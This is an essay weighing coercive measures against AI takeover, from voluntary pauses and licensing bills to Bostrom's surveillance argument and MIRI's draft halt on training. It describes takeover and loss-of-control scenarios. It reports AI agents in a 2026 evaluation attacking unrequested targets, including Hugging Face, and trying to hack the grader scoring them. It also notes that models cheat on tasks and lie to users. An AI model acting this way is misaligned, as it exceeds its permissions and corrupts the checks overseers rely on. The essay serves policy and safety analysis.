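# Whether Measures to Prevent AI Takeover Are Too Risky or Too Coercive

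## The danger, the proposed measures and the liberties at stake

AI takeover means AI systems gaining decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. Proposals to prevent it range from audits of a few companies to worldwide limits on computing power and even attacks on data centres. Critics object that the stronger measures could lead to war or tyranny, or would restrict freedom more than any government has the right to. Defenders answer that the danger is large enough to justify restrictions they would reject in almost any other field.

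### Two ways of losing control

The usual argument for expecting a takeover attempt starts with AI speeding up AI research. If that happens, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the combined cognitive capability of AI systems will far exceed humanity's, and many of them will act towards goals. Systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer to be fully in control. By then, human overseers will struggle to notice or even understand bad behaviour, so they will be poorly placed to stop these systems. Researchers have no widely agreed method for preventing this.

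*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might detect and respond to such threats, briefly describes a hypothetical takeover. Highly intelligent AI agents research new weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The system gathers resources and influence until it can confidently overpower humanity, then attempts to do so, perhaps after provoking a war between great powers.

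Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture. It does not require an AI revolt. In a 2025 paper, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people's work, votes and spending. If these institutions stopped depending on human work and thought, they would lose one of the things that tie them to human interests.

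A scenario from the same profile begins with a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat its human competitors, and other firms copy it. Politicians take on AI advisers and win elections. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets. Government officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Nobody lies in this scenario, and the AI systems follow instructions throughout.

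That difference affects which measures could help. An emergency shutdown is an obvious precaution against a system that is plotting a takeover, but it does little good when everyone who could order it profits from keeping the system running. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest other measures, such as progressive taxes on AI revenue and rules that require human oversight. Most of the coercive proposals in dispute are meant to prevent takeover.

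The boundary between the two dangers is not sharp. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) says that a slow loss of control might be more plausible than the better-known scenario in which a single system rapidly becomes more intelligent. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes so much disruption that people can no longer set goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely any of this is, and 80,000 Hours says it feels "very uncertain" about the gradual scenarios.

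In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to find and exploit security holes, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, recounts in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast based on a competitor's accident, though he says that similar, less severe incidents had also happened at Anthropic.

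### Coercion and two ideas of liberty

Coercion means using force or the threat of penalties to make people act or refrain from acting. Almost everyone agrees that it reduces liberty, but philosophers disagree about whether people can lose liberty when nobody coerces them.

Isaiah Berlin used the term negative liberty, also called non-interference, for the view that a person is free to the extent that others do not obstruct her. Philip Pettit and other "republican" theorists (the word refers to a tradition of political thought, not the American party) think this view is incomplete and understand liberty as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit's standard example is a slave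 whose kindly master never interferes. Nobody obstructs the slave, but he lives at his master's discretion and will probably adjust what he does to what he thinks the master would tolerate.

Suppose a government agency may read the records of any data centre and stop any computation it dislikes, without a warrant or any oversight by a court, but never uses this power in ten years. On the non-interference view, a researcher who ran her experiments during that time has lost no freedom. On Pettit's view, the agency has dominated her since it received the power, and if she dropped a project to avoid its attention, she has behaved much as the slave does.

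Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the non-interference view against this kind of example. They argue, roughly, that a power its holder may well use already reduces the set of things a person can do, so the view can account for that loss without any new concept. They see no loss of freedom if the holder would never use the power.

Interference can also occur without domination. A published limit on training runs, which a legislature passed and a court can review, interferes with every company that wants to exceed it, but it need not dominate them, since no official can apply it at whim. Companies can dominate people too. Hamilton directs his own argument at technology companies, whose algorithms and executives hold unaccountable power over users and elections. Someone who values non-domination therefore has reason to fear both a regulator with sweeping discretion and an unregulated AI company.

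### The measures, from mildest to harshest

Proposals with harsher penalties also tend to reach people further removed from the handful of companies at the frontier of AI capability.

| Measure | Whom it constrains | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The company that pauses | None in law | Exists |
| Reporting and audit duties | Developers of the largest models | Fines | Exist in some places; US federal bills proposed |
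| Licensing | The same developers | No permission to release or train; fines | Proposed in US federal bills |
| Limits on access to models | Customers and the public | Refusal of service | Exist as company policy |
| Monitoring of chips | Chip makers, buyers, data-centre owners | Fines, prison, loss of supply | Export controls exist; monitoring of use proposed |
| Bans on training and research | Anyone with the hardware or the knowledge | Prosecution or sanctions | Proposed |
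| Sabotage or military force | Those who defy a ban, and whoever is nearby | Destruction, injury, death | Proposed |

**Voluntary pauses.** OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It also began trialling a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successor.

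Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure, which is plausible, since a company that waits alone bears the commercial loss itself. OpenAI has complained that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). None of this amounts to a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI. OpenAI released two new models on 17 November, and a week later neither company had announced a general suspension of releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

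In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These look like the duties on the next rung, but the accord is voluntary and creates no government-appointed auditor. A White House body has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, but no statute punishes them for missing the deadline.

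**Reporting and audit duties** are the first of these measures to carry legal penalties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a unit of computation). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that belongs to the rungs above.

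**Licensing and stop orders.** Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission in advance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in this field, but the power to issue emergency stop orders would take effect almost immediately.

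A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order would bring fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but as drafted it would apparently not have applied to that breach. It covers only systems on offer to outsiders and only incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

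Some of the pressure for such laws comes from the industry. In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November he turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. Under them, authorities could block a model's training as well as its release if it posed unacceptable risks or fell short of safety standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This power would cover his own company, Anthropic, but he opposes a general stop or pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

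It is unclear whether any of this will become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, and some Republicans may join them, but Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, as AP noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Limiting access to an AI model shifts the burden from the developer to everyone who would have used the model. Companies already withhold some capabilities, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models entirely in-house.

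Chip controls go further, because compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, depends on hardware that officials can count and trace. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and exporters who break the rules risk fines and prison. Enforcement is less certain. The data-centre company Megaspeed faces allegations that it helped to get restricted chips to China, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for tighter controls in the year-end defence bill. Export controls govern where chips go, but an enforced limit on training would probably need continuous checks on what their owners compute with them, which are still only a proposal.

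**Bans and force.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long advocated a halt, has drafted an international agreement that would cap training and forbid some research. Hashim and colleagues read the SAFE AI Act as in effect letting officials ban fully automated AI research. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) may surpass people. They present this as a basis for shared industry standards but don't say who would enforce it. Measures that go beyond bans include sabotage and military strikes against those who build anyway. One example is a "pivotal act", in which the first group with very powerful AI takes a single drastic action that stops everyone else.

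The ladder ranks measures by coercion, and ranking them by domination would give a different order. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. If so, American developers already need something like permission, but no statute limits the grounds on which officials may refuse it. A licensing law with stated criteria and a right of appeal would carry heavier penalties but leave companies less exposed to one official's arbitrary decisions.

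### Too risky, or wrong even if it works

The charge that such measures go too far mixes two complaints. One is about consequences. A critic may say that chip monitoring would give a future dictator the tool he needs, or that threats against data centres would start a war between nuclear powers. These are predictions that evidence can weaken, and they have to be weighed against the opposing prediction that AI will take over without the measure.

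The objection that these measures are too coercive can hold even if they turn out well. A state might forbid a graduate student to publish a more efficient way of training models and threaten her with prison. Even if the ban works, no tyranny follows, and the state lifts it after ten years, she can still say that the state wronged her. The good outcome does not settle the matter, just as a fall in crime does not justify every arrest. Defenders of the ban have to show that it was proportionate, meaning that it was necessary and that its harm did not exceed the good it secured.

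A measure can be too risky without being too coercive, or too coercive without being too risky. A voluntary pause coerces nobody, but if the most careful company pauses and a careless one overtakes it, the danger may grow. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is also an objection about risk. A narrow research ban in a well-governed country might carry almost no risk of catastrophe and still be unjust to the people it silences. Evidence about whether a measure would work matters to both objections, because a restriction that fails to lower the danger cannot be necessary for lowering it, but such evidence alone could settle only the objection about risk.

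## Bostrom's argument for surveillance and global governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a widely cited case for very intrusive measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His argument is about technology in general, with little about AI takeover. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

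### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that people could have made a bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

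In this scenario, a government could ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain the ban without giving away the secret. Students expelled from their departments would speculate about the reason until some of them guessed it, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. After nuclear explosions destroyed a few cities, the government might try to confiscate all glass and batteries. Broken glass would still be scattered across the landscape for years, so enforcement would come to involve paid informers, police raids on homes and perhaps execution on the spot for possession. That is the optimistic version; in the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

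Nature happens not to work this way, but nobody chose that or knew it before physicists worked it out. Bostrom therefore thinks the next invention could turn out differently.

### The hypothesis

The formal claim is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

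Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population. He sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He presumes that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept a lot more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

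The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

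The word "unless" in the hypothesis means that civilisation could still avoid devastation, either by stopping technological development or by changing one of these three features. Bostrom rejects a general stop to technology as unrealistic, and as so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

Bostrom finds changing people's motives no more promising where individuals can cause the disaster. Nobody knows in advance whether such a technology would let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. There are nearly four such ranges between a million and eight billion. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause such destruction if they could, would offset less than a third of one tenfold increase in deadliness,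 so it would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The remaining options are policing and global governance.

### Why he thinks the world might need both

Which of the two would help depends on how the disaster comes about, and Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the disaster comes about | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
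| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to hit back | Global governance |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Regulation, with global governance to bring in unwilling states |
| 0 | Everyone goes ahead in good faith and turns out to be wrong about the risk | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | Greater caution, provided that nobody less cautious follows |

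Threats of punishment cannot prevent what Bostrom calls Type 1 catastrophes, in which individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, because some people would act even if they knew they would be caught. If one person in a million belongs to this group, which Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", there are about 8,000 of them, and each could destroy a city if nuclear weapons were easy to make. The state would have to catch them while they were still preparing.

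Policing does much less to address Type 2a vulnerabilities, where the state itself may attack. A government with perfect control over its own citizens can still launch a first strike. Bostrom notes that states' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda made the bloodiest wars possible, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could just as easily make this kind of vulnerability worse. As a remedy, he proposes an authority that can hold states to an agreement even when they have strong reasons to break it.

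Some dangers would call for both surveillance and global governance. If one release of an engineered virus could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens closely enough, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom compares such a country, even if otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

### The High-tech Panopticon

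To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may question the wearer, or send an inspector, a drone or an armed response unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse.

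Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to around $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. With eight billion people, that hypothetical price comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might then pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

Waiting until a black ball appears to build the system could be too late, because building it would take years and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Bostrom also doubts that danger alone produces agreement, since the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. One alternative is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it, and suggests requiring several independent parties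 to consent before the system could operate.

If liberty is non-domination, as Philip Pettit holds, even this standby version would subject everyone to domination from the day it was ready, unless requiring the consent of those independent parties actually prevented anyone from using it at will.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom's paper is more guarded than the proposal for world surveillance that critics often take it to be. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he will discuss "almost nothing" of the potential downsides of stronger policing and global governance, because people already know them well, but he does list several. For instance, despots could use the tools against rebels, and a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He concludes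 that the hypothesis provides one reason in favour of these powers, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether that reason outweighs the other considerations. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

The misreading is not wholly the critics' fault, because readers can reasonably find parts of the paper alarming. In its opening policy summary, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He adds that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

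A higher probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true also does not necessarily strengthen the reason for surveillance and global governance, because the world might be vulnerable in a way that monitoring individuals would not fix. For AI takeover, whether such monitoring would help matters more than whether there is some technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it.

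### Which type AI takeover belongs to

In an endnote, Bostrom says a race to build superintelligence could be a real case of Type 2a. His nuclear history shows why an accident can count as Type 2a. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed it would not. Suppose they had instead shown a 1 per cent chance, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders might well have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Nobody wants to destroy the world in this case, but each side has a reason to run the risk. A leading AI company faces much the same choice if it must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to a more reckless rival.

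As long as training the most capable AI systems takes large data centres, only a few companies and states can do it. They need an agreement on what not to build and a way to check that the others keep it. Making everyone in the world wear a camera would add almost nothing to that. So a reader could accept Bostrom's whole argument and still see no reason in it, at present, to build the Panopticon to prevent AI takeover. The argument is a stronger case for monitoring AI chips and for binding agreements between governments. These measures are also intrusive, but they mainly affect people who own or run a lot of hardware.

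If training became cheap enough for a small group to build a system capable of takeover, the situation would become like that of easy nukes, but worse. An easy nuke is dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to blow up a city, whereas a start-up that only wanted to make money could lose control of a powerful AI system. The danger would then come from careless people as well as those who want mass destruction, and the careless are far more numerous. Heavy penalties would deter some of them, since they have ordinary lives to lose, but not a developer who sincerely believed that her system was safe. The case for monitoring individuals, or at least every sufficiently powerful computer, would then regain its full strength.

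Bostrom suggests that some black balls might at first need specialised equipment, so that only a small group could use them for several years. Screening that group would lower the risk for a while and leave time to prepare a more lasting solution. AI may now be in a similar period. Its length depends largely on how fast the cost of training falls, but it could end early if a finished model is published or stolen, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

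A takeover could also be a case of Type 0. All the leading developers might cooperate in studying a system and wrongly agree that it was safe. A world authority would not help much then, because it would probably have approved the launch.

Gradual disempowerment looks most like Type 2b, since each firm gains a little by replacing its staff with AI and the harm adds up. Bostrom sees no need to stop people in advance from causing slow, visible harms of that kind, because the authorities can hold them to account afterwards. But if AI pushed people out of power while GDP grew and nobody died, the outcome wouldn't meet either threshold in his definition of devastation, and neither would a bloodless takeover. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction or the permanent blighting of humanity's potential, which could cover both.

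### Can anyone tell whether the world is vulnerable?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. This hypothesis holds, roughly, that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is today. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, held this view for most of his life but now doubts it. He complains that many technologists treat it as obvious and refuse to argue for it.

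Nielsen illustrates the doubt with an imaginary planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to think one possible. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and an intense spark, the magnesium catches, and the heat frees more oxygen from the air until the fire has spread across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, and he admits that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual way. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would refute the friendly view, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

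The magnesium planet example shows that a vulnerable world is possible, but not how likely it is that humans live in one. That is a weak basis for permanent surveillance of everybody. The case for controls on AI can rest on more direct evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests and how hard their developers find it to control them, and it would hold even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were false.

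Nielsen is very reluctant to accept anything like the Panopticon and suspects that there are alternatives, though he does not name any. Still, he asks whether someone could design surveillance that detects catastrophic plots and also guarantees liberties at least as good as today's. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance" and offers it as a counterpoint to research on provably safe AI. He argues that safe designs help only if good actors build the superintelligence, since a bad actor can ignore them, while surveillance could constrain bad actors too.

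Past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, so Bostrom thinks their designers left obvious improvements untried, and this encourages him. He also points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet seems to have done relatively little harm. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because Apple cannot arrest anyone. He partly concedes this when he says that Apple lacks life-and-death power over him, but an agency that had to stop people from building weapons would need that power. No one has yet produced the design he asks for, either.

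### Antidotes, and governments that cannot be trusted with the urn

Another reply to Bostrom defends the Enlightenment values of political liberty and technological progress by arguing that they serve his own aim of reducing catastrophic risk. One technology can protect against the dangers of another. Cheap vaccines and good masks, for example, protect people against engineered viruses without surveillance. Suppose an urn holds a black ball, which is a dangerous technology, and a white ball, which is its antidote. People who draw one ball at a time will draw the black ball first half the time, but if they draw both at once, they always get the antidote with it. On this view, free societies should invent widely and fast, because a slow and cautious society may meet a danger long before it finds the protection.

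An antidote helps only once it is in place, and a vaccine would have to reach billions of people to counter a virus that needs only one release. Bostrom's definition also excludes technologies that ordinary defences could contain, since these would not make devastation extremely likely. The lag could be worse with AI. If researchers found a way to control superintelligence in the same month that a company rushed to launch one without it, the discovery might be useless.

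The second half of this reply, that an authority able to prevent a disaster may not choose to, is stronger. Bostrom writes that once effective global governance exists, the solution to a danger like the nuclear first strike "becomes trivial", because the authority can simply prohibit the destructive use. But governments still subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming, although they have long had the power to stop. Supporters of his argument can answer that a captured or indifferent authority would not count as effective. That is fair, but the hard part is then creating an authority that meets this definition. Bostrom's own historical account includes a worrying example, in which Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb and the US government set out to build one as quickly as possible.

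People who fear AI takeover have a further reason to object to the Panopticon, which would connect an AI system to a live view of almost everyone on Earth and to the police. Bostrom leaves decisions to human officers and imagines software that only flags suspicious footage, which is far short of superintelligence. But an AI system that gained control of the Panopticon would still have much of what it needed to take over.

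### Surveillance that makes enemies

Milan Ćirković of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade argues that oppression adds to the apocalyptic residual. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom's in the same journal, names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a gifted physics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade. Ćirković warns that if surveillance and policing drift towards totalitarianism, they may turn more people into enemies of civilisation, whose existence then seems to justify more surveillance. He wants governments to limit totalitarian movements and work on deradicalisation.

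A character in a novel is weak evidence, and although he cites scholars on the death-loving side of totalitarian movements, he does not estimate how many people surveillance would radicalise. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens the point. If halving the apocalyptic residual lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much, and effective policing could easily outweigh that increase. Radicalisation would matter more if the policing worked badly, because the state would have made new enemies it could not stop.

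Ćirković's other suggestion is to look into the urn before drawing. Researchers could map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to learn which branches to avoid. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car because she understands how its parts fit together. Some object that the space of technologies is far too complex to map. He replies that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

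The map could itself be dangerous, because it would show malicious readers where to look. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can create them in this way. Nielsen thinks this has already happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several power-hungry people to found what became the leading companies. A map would also come rather late for AI takeover, since the companies already know roughly which path they are on and disagree about how dangerous it is.

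Ćirković offers both ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework, and he defends Bostrom against critics who think the paper promotes totalitarianism. He accepts that something like the Panopticon could prove necessary if the world is unlucky enough. His worry about radicalisation is a far weaker objection to inspections of large data centres, because these would give most people no comparable grievance.

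## An enforced international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft agreement that the research institute MIRI published in November 2025. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere, perhaps for decades. The agreement would depend mainly on inspections of data centres. Scher and colleagues don't expect any government to sign it soon, but they want a text ready in case leaders become alarmed enough to need one.

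### The case for binding everyone

The argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system share human goals, a problem known as alignment. An automated process, rather than a programmer, sets a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Nobody can work out from those numbers why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that companies have not even solved much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden output, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

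A failure of alignment might also be impossible to undo. The authors think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented disasters from the misuse of AI, but a system that permanently took power from people would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Since no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, a developer could build a system capable of taking power without knowing it. The halt would therefore have to begin well before AI reaches that level of capability.

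One reckless developer would be enough to cause the disaster. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal that covered only those two countries might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country, including those that refuse to sign.

This argument does not assume that catastrophe is likely. They write that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and point out that regulators, for example in the nuclear industry, already take strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

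That figure is worrying, but it is based on opinions, and most respondents gave a figure below 10 per cent. The size of the danger also cannot justify the halt by itself. A halt that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8 but added a 3 per cent chance of an equally bad disaster would make things worse overall, however unacceptable a 10 per cent risk is. Much depends on whether the enforcement would work.

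### Limits on training

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would set the detailed limits, subject to either country's veto, and its director-general could tighten them for 30 days in an emergency without prior approval. Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

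| Computing power used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, listed methods only, consent of US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

These rules would affect developers first. The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the amount at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, developers had already trained about 30 models above the EU threshold by 2025. The leading companies could keep selling access to their existing models but could not train larger ones.

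Smaller developers would need permission. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would have to submit its code, let officials examine its data under supervision, and obtain written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector could refuse, and the draft does not limit the grounds. On Pettit's view of liberty, the company would be dominated even if both inspectors always gave approval. The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe, in some cases above the upper limit.

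Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) came with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same thresholds but spreads power more widely. A new international agency would approve the medium-sized runs. If the agency neither answered nor asked for more time within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The agency's 15-member council would decide most matters by majority, but any party could block an amendment to the main text.

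In MIRI's November version, the United States and China could amend the agreement for everybody. Scher and colleagues say this reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small council can respond faster. Both points are reasonable, but they give a country like Brazil or India little reason to regard the rules as its own.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

A limit on training has little effect if nobody can tell who is training what. The MIRI draft would therefore require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a 10^22 FLOP training run in about a week, but a 10^24 FLOP run would take them two years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete the larger run in under three hours.

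Governments would first have to find the chips. They would require owners to register them, go through manufacturers' sales records, interview technicians and run sting operations against smugglers. They would also search satellite images for large buildings with unusual heat or power lines, and inspectors might visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. The authors want clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The text of the agreement gives members 120 days to bring all clusters above 16 under monitoring, but the paper's timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters.

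Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000. By their figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach the banned amount of training in under twelve days. That training would not necessarily produce anything dangerous, since they set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. Still, the halt would depend heavily on informers and paperwork, and smugglers already have experience moving chips. The authors estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have reached China illegally.

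Chip owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. A laboratory with a smaller cluster might have to move its chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. MIRI compares the 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners would need approval to transfer chips and official oversight to dispose of broken ones. The rules would cover every supercomputer, including those used only to model the weather, though some sites could face lighter checks.

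Inspectors would then have to verify what the chips are doing. They might use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun a declared job to see whether the results match. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. If inspectors could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors might also be unable to do all this without reading private data.

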